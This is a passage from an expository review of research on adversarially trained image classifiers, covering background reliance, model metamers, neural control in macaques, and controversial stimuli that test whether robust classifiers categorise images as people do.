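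Li and colleagues found the same disadvantage in other architectures, and it grew with the training budget. They conclude that adversarial training can harm this kind of robustness. Lower accuracy could explain part of the harm, because more accurate models generally lost less. Zero-shot CLIP was not adversarially trained and is 80.0% accurate on the unedited photographs. It lost 19.1 points on average, about the same as the robust ResNet-50.

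### Why robust models may rely more on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-9, a dataset introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Its images show objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one, and the background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. The gap was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50.

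Their theory explains why the norm matters. If an object feature and a background feature have the same value in nearly all training images, a linear model could give the object feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can shift the output by ε in the first case but only by 0.71ε in the second, because the weights have a smaller Euclidean length. Using the background therefore weakens the attack.

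An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the output by ε in both cases because the absolute weights have the same sum. The background feature reduces this shift only if it has a larger scale. If the background values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect on the output as 0.5 did before, and the largest shift falls to 0.67ε. A large area of water or grass might be such a feature.

Moayeri and colleagues also checked whether the robust models' low accuracy could explain the results. They divided each model's accuracy on two other kinds of images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For images with noise, blur and similar damage, the ratio was about the same for robust and standard models. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions, the ratio was lower for the robust models. If the robust models were just weaker in general,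 both ratios would have been lower. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so background may not explain the whole difference.

Standard networks also rely on features outside the object, like the diving cages in Boreiko and colleagues' edits towards "white shark". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that contain such a feature but not the object, and found that they heavily influenced every model trained only on the 1,000-category ImageNet. Features found with a robust model also misled the other classifiers, which suggests that the training data is the main cause. *Corner Cases* (2025), a more recent study of object size and position, cites earlier work that also found the data more important than the training method.

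### Features in the output and in the hidden layers

All these tests measure a network's answers, which can differ more between networks than the features their hidden layers encode. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations before it, so two networks could encode the same features and still answer differently because their last-layer weights differ. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 reduced its reliance on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy on the original photographs. The earlier layers had therefore encoded more about the objects than the network's original answers showed.

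Two models' ImageNet answers can also differ less than their features do, because the answers don't reflect features that the last layer ignores. Kihara and colleagues kept the hidden layers of their ResNet-34s fixed and trained a new last layer for each of 19 other datasets. The adversarially trained network was on average 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one, but the difference varied widely between datasets. The adversarially trained network was 14.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 9.1 points less accurate on a dataset of textures.

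The texture result suggests that adversarial training removed some texture information from the hidden layers, or at least made it harder to use. The network still classified 51.0% of the texture images correctly, so much of that information remained. The loss may not be specific to texture, because accuracy fell about as much on flowers (9.4 points) and food (9.5 points).

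## Whether robust models share people's categories

When an edit changes a robust classifier's label, people often see the new category too. This shows that people and the classifier respond to some of the same changes, but it leaves most of the classifier's category boundaries untested. In stricter comparisons of robust and standard models, the robust ones generally match people's judgments more closely, though they still disagree with people about many images.

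### Edits that change people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) edited photographs and asked people to classify them. They used four ResNet-50s to guide the edits, one standard and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

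The largest edits in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, or about 20 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 has little effect on people's answers. Edits of this length guided by the standard network also had almost no effect. After edits guided by the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

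That figure alone is weak evidence, because a person guessing at random among nine categories would also miss the original one 89% of the time. The targeted edits are more informative. When the robust network guided an edit towards a chosen category, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Moving the photograph the same distance towards a random picture of the target class did not have this effect. When the network edited arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, people still picked the target 55% of the time.

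Gaziv and colleagues call these edits "wormholes" between human percepts because people were thought to be insensitive to such small changes. The result is less surprising if the edits change what the picture shows, as the smaller edit did when it replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple.

People and the robust network agree only partly. People typically needed about twice as large a change to switch their answer as a second robust network did, which was trained in the same way from different random weights. An edit of intermediate size can therefore change the network's answer but not most people's, which makes it an adversarial example. The test is also easy because it uses nine broad categories, so a network could pass it and still misplace the boundary between two dog breeds.

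### Images with matching activations

These edits reveal changes that a robust network responds to. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for changes that a network ignores. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at some stage of the network. To make one, they started from random noise and changed the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

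‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A stands for the photograph's activations at that stage and A′ for those of the new image. Engstrom and colleagues had matched activations in a similar way, but they usually judged the results by eye. Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs and asked people to sort them into 16 categories.

When two images produce matching activations at one stage of a network, their activations also match at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same answer. If the network ignores only differences that do not matter to people, people should put both images in the same category too. Adversarial robustness does not guarantee this, because it means that the network gives the same answer to images that look alike to people. The metamer test measures whether people put images with matching activations in the same category.

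Metamers from the late stages of standard networks mostly looked like noise, and people classified them with close to chance accuracy. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every network tested, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same effect. People still recognised late-stage metamers of robust networks less well than natural photographs.

Two of the controls are relevant to the explanations based on texture and blurring. Training on stylised images, which raises shape bias, did not make metamers more recognisable. Penalising fine detail during the search made a standard AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. Insensitivity to fine detail is therefore probably only part of what adversarial training adds.

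More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness and metamer recognisability were correlated (ρ = 0.73), mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One reduced the distortion that arises when a network shrinks its internal images, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much more recognisable, especially at intermediate stages.

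Much of what each network ignored was specific to that network. When people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either, and adversarially training a network made its metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images, while metamers from a single network's late layers remain unrecognisable.

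### Controlling neurons

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared networks directly with the brain by recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques. They used a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict how strongly each recording site would respond to a photograph. A standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted these responses about equally well.

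They then used each network to edit ten photographs in 11 steps, from a low predicted response to a high one, and showed the images to the same monkey the next day. In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.855 for edits made with the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. These averages cover only five sites per monkey, all in regions that respond to faces, but the difference is large in both animals.

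The same team later tested ten networks on five macaques. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports that adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers controlled neurons most consistently, although most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) also used image edits guided by a robust network to change neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex.

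*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains why good prediction does not ensure control. If the predicted response is w·x, where x is the network's features and w their weights, an error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies between photographs barely affects the predictions. But an edit that follows w will change that feature, and the neuron may not respond to the change. The same problem arose in the two-direction example, where the standard classifier had a large weight on a direction in which real photographs do not vary.

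Some networks that failed to control neurons could still predict which images made by other networks would control them. Similarly, in Väth's experiment, standard classifiers recognised many of the edits made for the robust model, although other networks rarely recognised edits made for the standard classifiers. A standard network may therefore respond to the right features even if following its gradient does not produce them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) finds the same weakness in models of the human brain, where an imperceptible edit could sharply change the brain response predicted from a standard network.

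The neural results concern features rather than categories. Two observers could respond to the same contours and still disagree about where the boundary between two classes lies.

### Images that split two classifiers

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced a more direct test of category boundaries. A controversial stimulus is an image that two classifiers confidently assign to different classes, so at most one can agree with a given person. On small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with robust classifiers over standard ones. But images on which two robust classifiers disagreed were often unrecognisable. Confidently classifying such an image is a fault, but it is weak evidence about the boundary between two classes, because these classifiers never learned to reject images that show no object.

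Reznik and colleagues therefore used the image generator BigGAN to keep the images object-like. They chose two robust classifiers, f and g, and two classes, A and B, and searched for an image x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This sum is small only when f assigns high probability to A and g assigns high probability to B. The search adjusted just 130 numbers, of which 128 determine the picture's details and two set the mix of the two classes. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates a group of candidates and moves towards the better ones, so it did not need the classifiers' gradients.

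The four robust classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) form six pairs, and the eight classes, which include golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship, form 56 ordered pairs. There were three images for each combination of classifier pair and class pair, or 1,008 in total. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every image received ten judgements.

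| Predictor of a participant's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Made to split that classifier from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four | Made with the other three classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | Made to split each of the four classifiers | 85.0–86.8% |

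### Why the four classifiers average 50%

The study's design forces the scores in the first row to average 50%, so that average is not evidence against the classifiers. On every image, the two classifiers being compared gave opposite answers and the participant had to choose one of them, so exactly one classifier matched each response. Each classifier also appeared in the same number of images. The four scores are 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%.

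Even if two classifiers each matched people on 99% of a generator's images, a search could find the rare images on which they disagree. Their agreement with people on those images would still average 50%.

Reznik and colleagues reply that the design did not force every classifier to score near 50%. They simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with realistic variation, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images designed to distinguish it from the others. They are right, but the other three would then have averaged about 38%. The experiment could have detected a classifier much closer to people than the others, and found none, but it could not have shown that all four were close to people.

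The same limit applies to the images on which people were unanimous, where the four classifiers scored 45.3% to 54.5%, and to the answers that participants marked as certain. People's agreement shows that many of the images were not ambiguous, so at least one classifier in the pair was plainly wrong about them. Such errors were also easy to find, since eight searches per combination of classifiers and classes yielded 991 of the 1,008 images. But this does not show how often the classifiers make such errors on unselected images.

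A second score takes the models' confidence into account and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation to people's answers. Its average is not fixed. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The two convolutional networks therefore tended to be somewhat more confident when they agreed with people.

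### Classifiers that took no part in the search

The 17 other robust classifiers are stronger evidence because the design did not fix their scores. On average, they matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time (17 points above chance), while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time (31 points above chance). The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0 points. The best of the 17 classifiers reached 73.2%.

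The comparison still favours people somewhat. Every image was chosen because two robust classifiers disagreed about it, and the other classifiers had similar training, so they may share some of the same errors. Nobody chose images because two people disagreed about them, which would be very difficult because it would require a search through one person's responses. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images selected for their difficulty to robust classifiers, and it might be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

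Pairs of these classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as the classifiers agreed with people. Many of their errors must differ from one classifier to the next, as with the metamers. If so, a majority vote of the 17 should match people better than a typical single classifier. This would be easy to check with the published data.

Agreement with people was not significantly related to a classifier's size, accuracy or robustness. This fits the metamer results, where the degree of robustness also mattered little among adversarially trained networks. But with only 17 classifiers, the study could easily have missed a modest relation.

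*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested 21 classifiers, all of them robust. The results support the title, but they cannot show whether robust classifiers are closer to people than standard ones. Golan and colleagues compared the two kinds on much smaller images, and people favoured the robust classifiers. Prince and colleagues made a similar comparison with neurons. When the standard and robust ResNet-50s made opposite predictions about an image, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses. An equivalent test of people's categories on ImageNet would use BigGAN images that a standard classifier and a robust one with the same architecture classify differently.

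The kind of adversarial training may matter too. All the classifiers came from work on ℓ∞ attacks. Gaziv and colleagues found that targeted edits guided by ℓ∞-trained networks were significantly weaker than those guided by ℓ2-trained ones, so ℓ2-trained classifiers might have done better on these images.

### Learning what images look like

Adversarial training constrains a classifier only near the training photographs. Reznik and colleagues suggest that a classifier might categorize images more as people do if it also learned which images are plausible, since this would give it a training signal farther from those photographs. In the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers with such a generative component predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative ones, which learn only to tell classes apart.

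Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the balance between the two aims while keeping the architecture and data the same. They used joint energy-based models, which treat an ordinary classifier's score f(x)[y] for class y as a measure of how plausible the image and label are together:

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual softmax probabilities follow from this formula, and so does a probability for the image itself:

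log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right rewards correct classification. The second rewards the network for giving high probability to real images, and in practice training also lowers the probability of images the network itself generates. A weight α sets the balance between the two terms, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training.

Chang Ortega and colleagues compared these networks with people on six benchmarks, and a mixture always matched people best. The best α was 0.3 for matching the image regions that mattered to a network with those that people had marked as informative, 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the other benchmarks. The best mixtures had a shape bias of nearly 0.7, well below people's.

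The poor results at α = 1 are partly to be expected, because a purely generative network never learns to assign labels and several benchmarks depend on them. The improvement over α = 0 is more informative, but the evidence varies by task. On one test of whether people can notice a distortion, the best mixture scored 57.5%, slightly below an older discriminative network's 58.4%.

The study does not include adversarially trained networks or controversial stimuli, so it does not show whether a generative component would correct the errors that Reznik and colleagues found. The ImageNet versions also take a compressed form of each image as input, from a separate autoencoder. A fair test would have to give an adversarially trained classifier the same compressed input.
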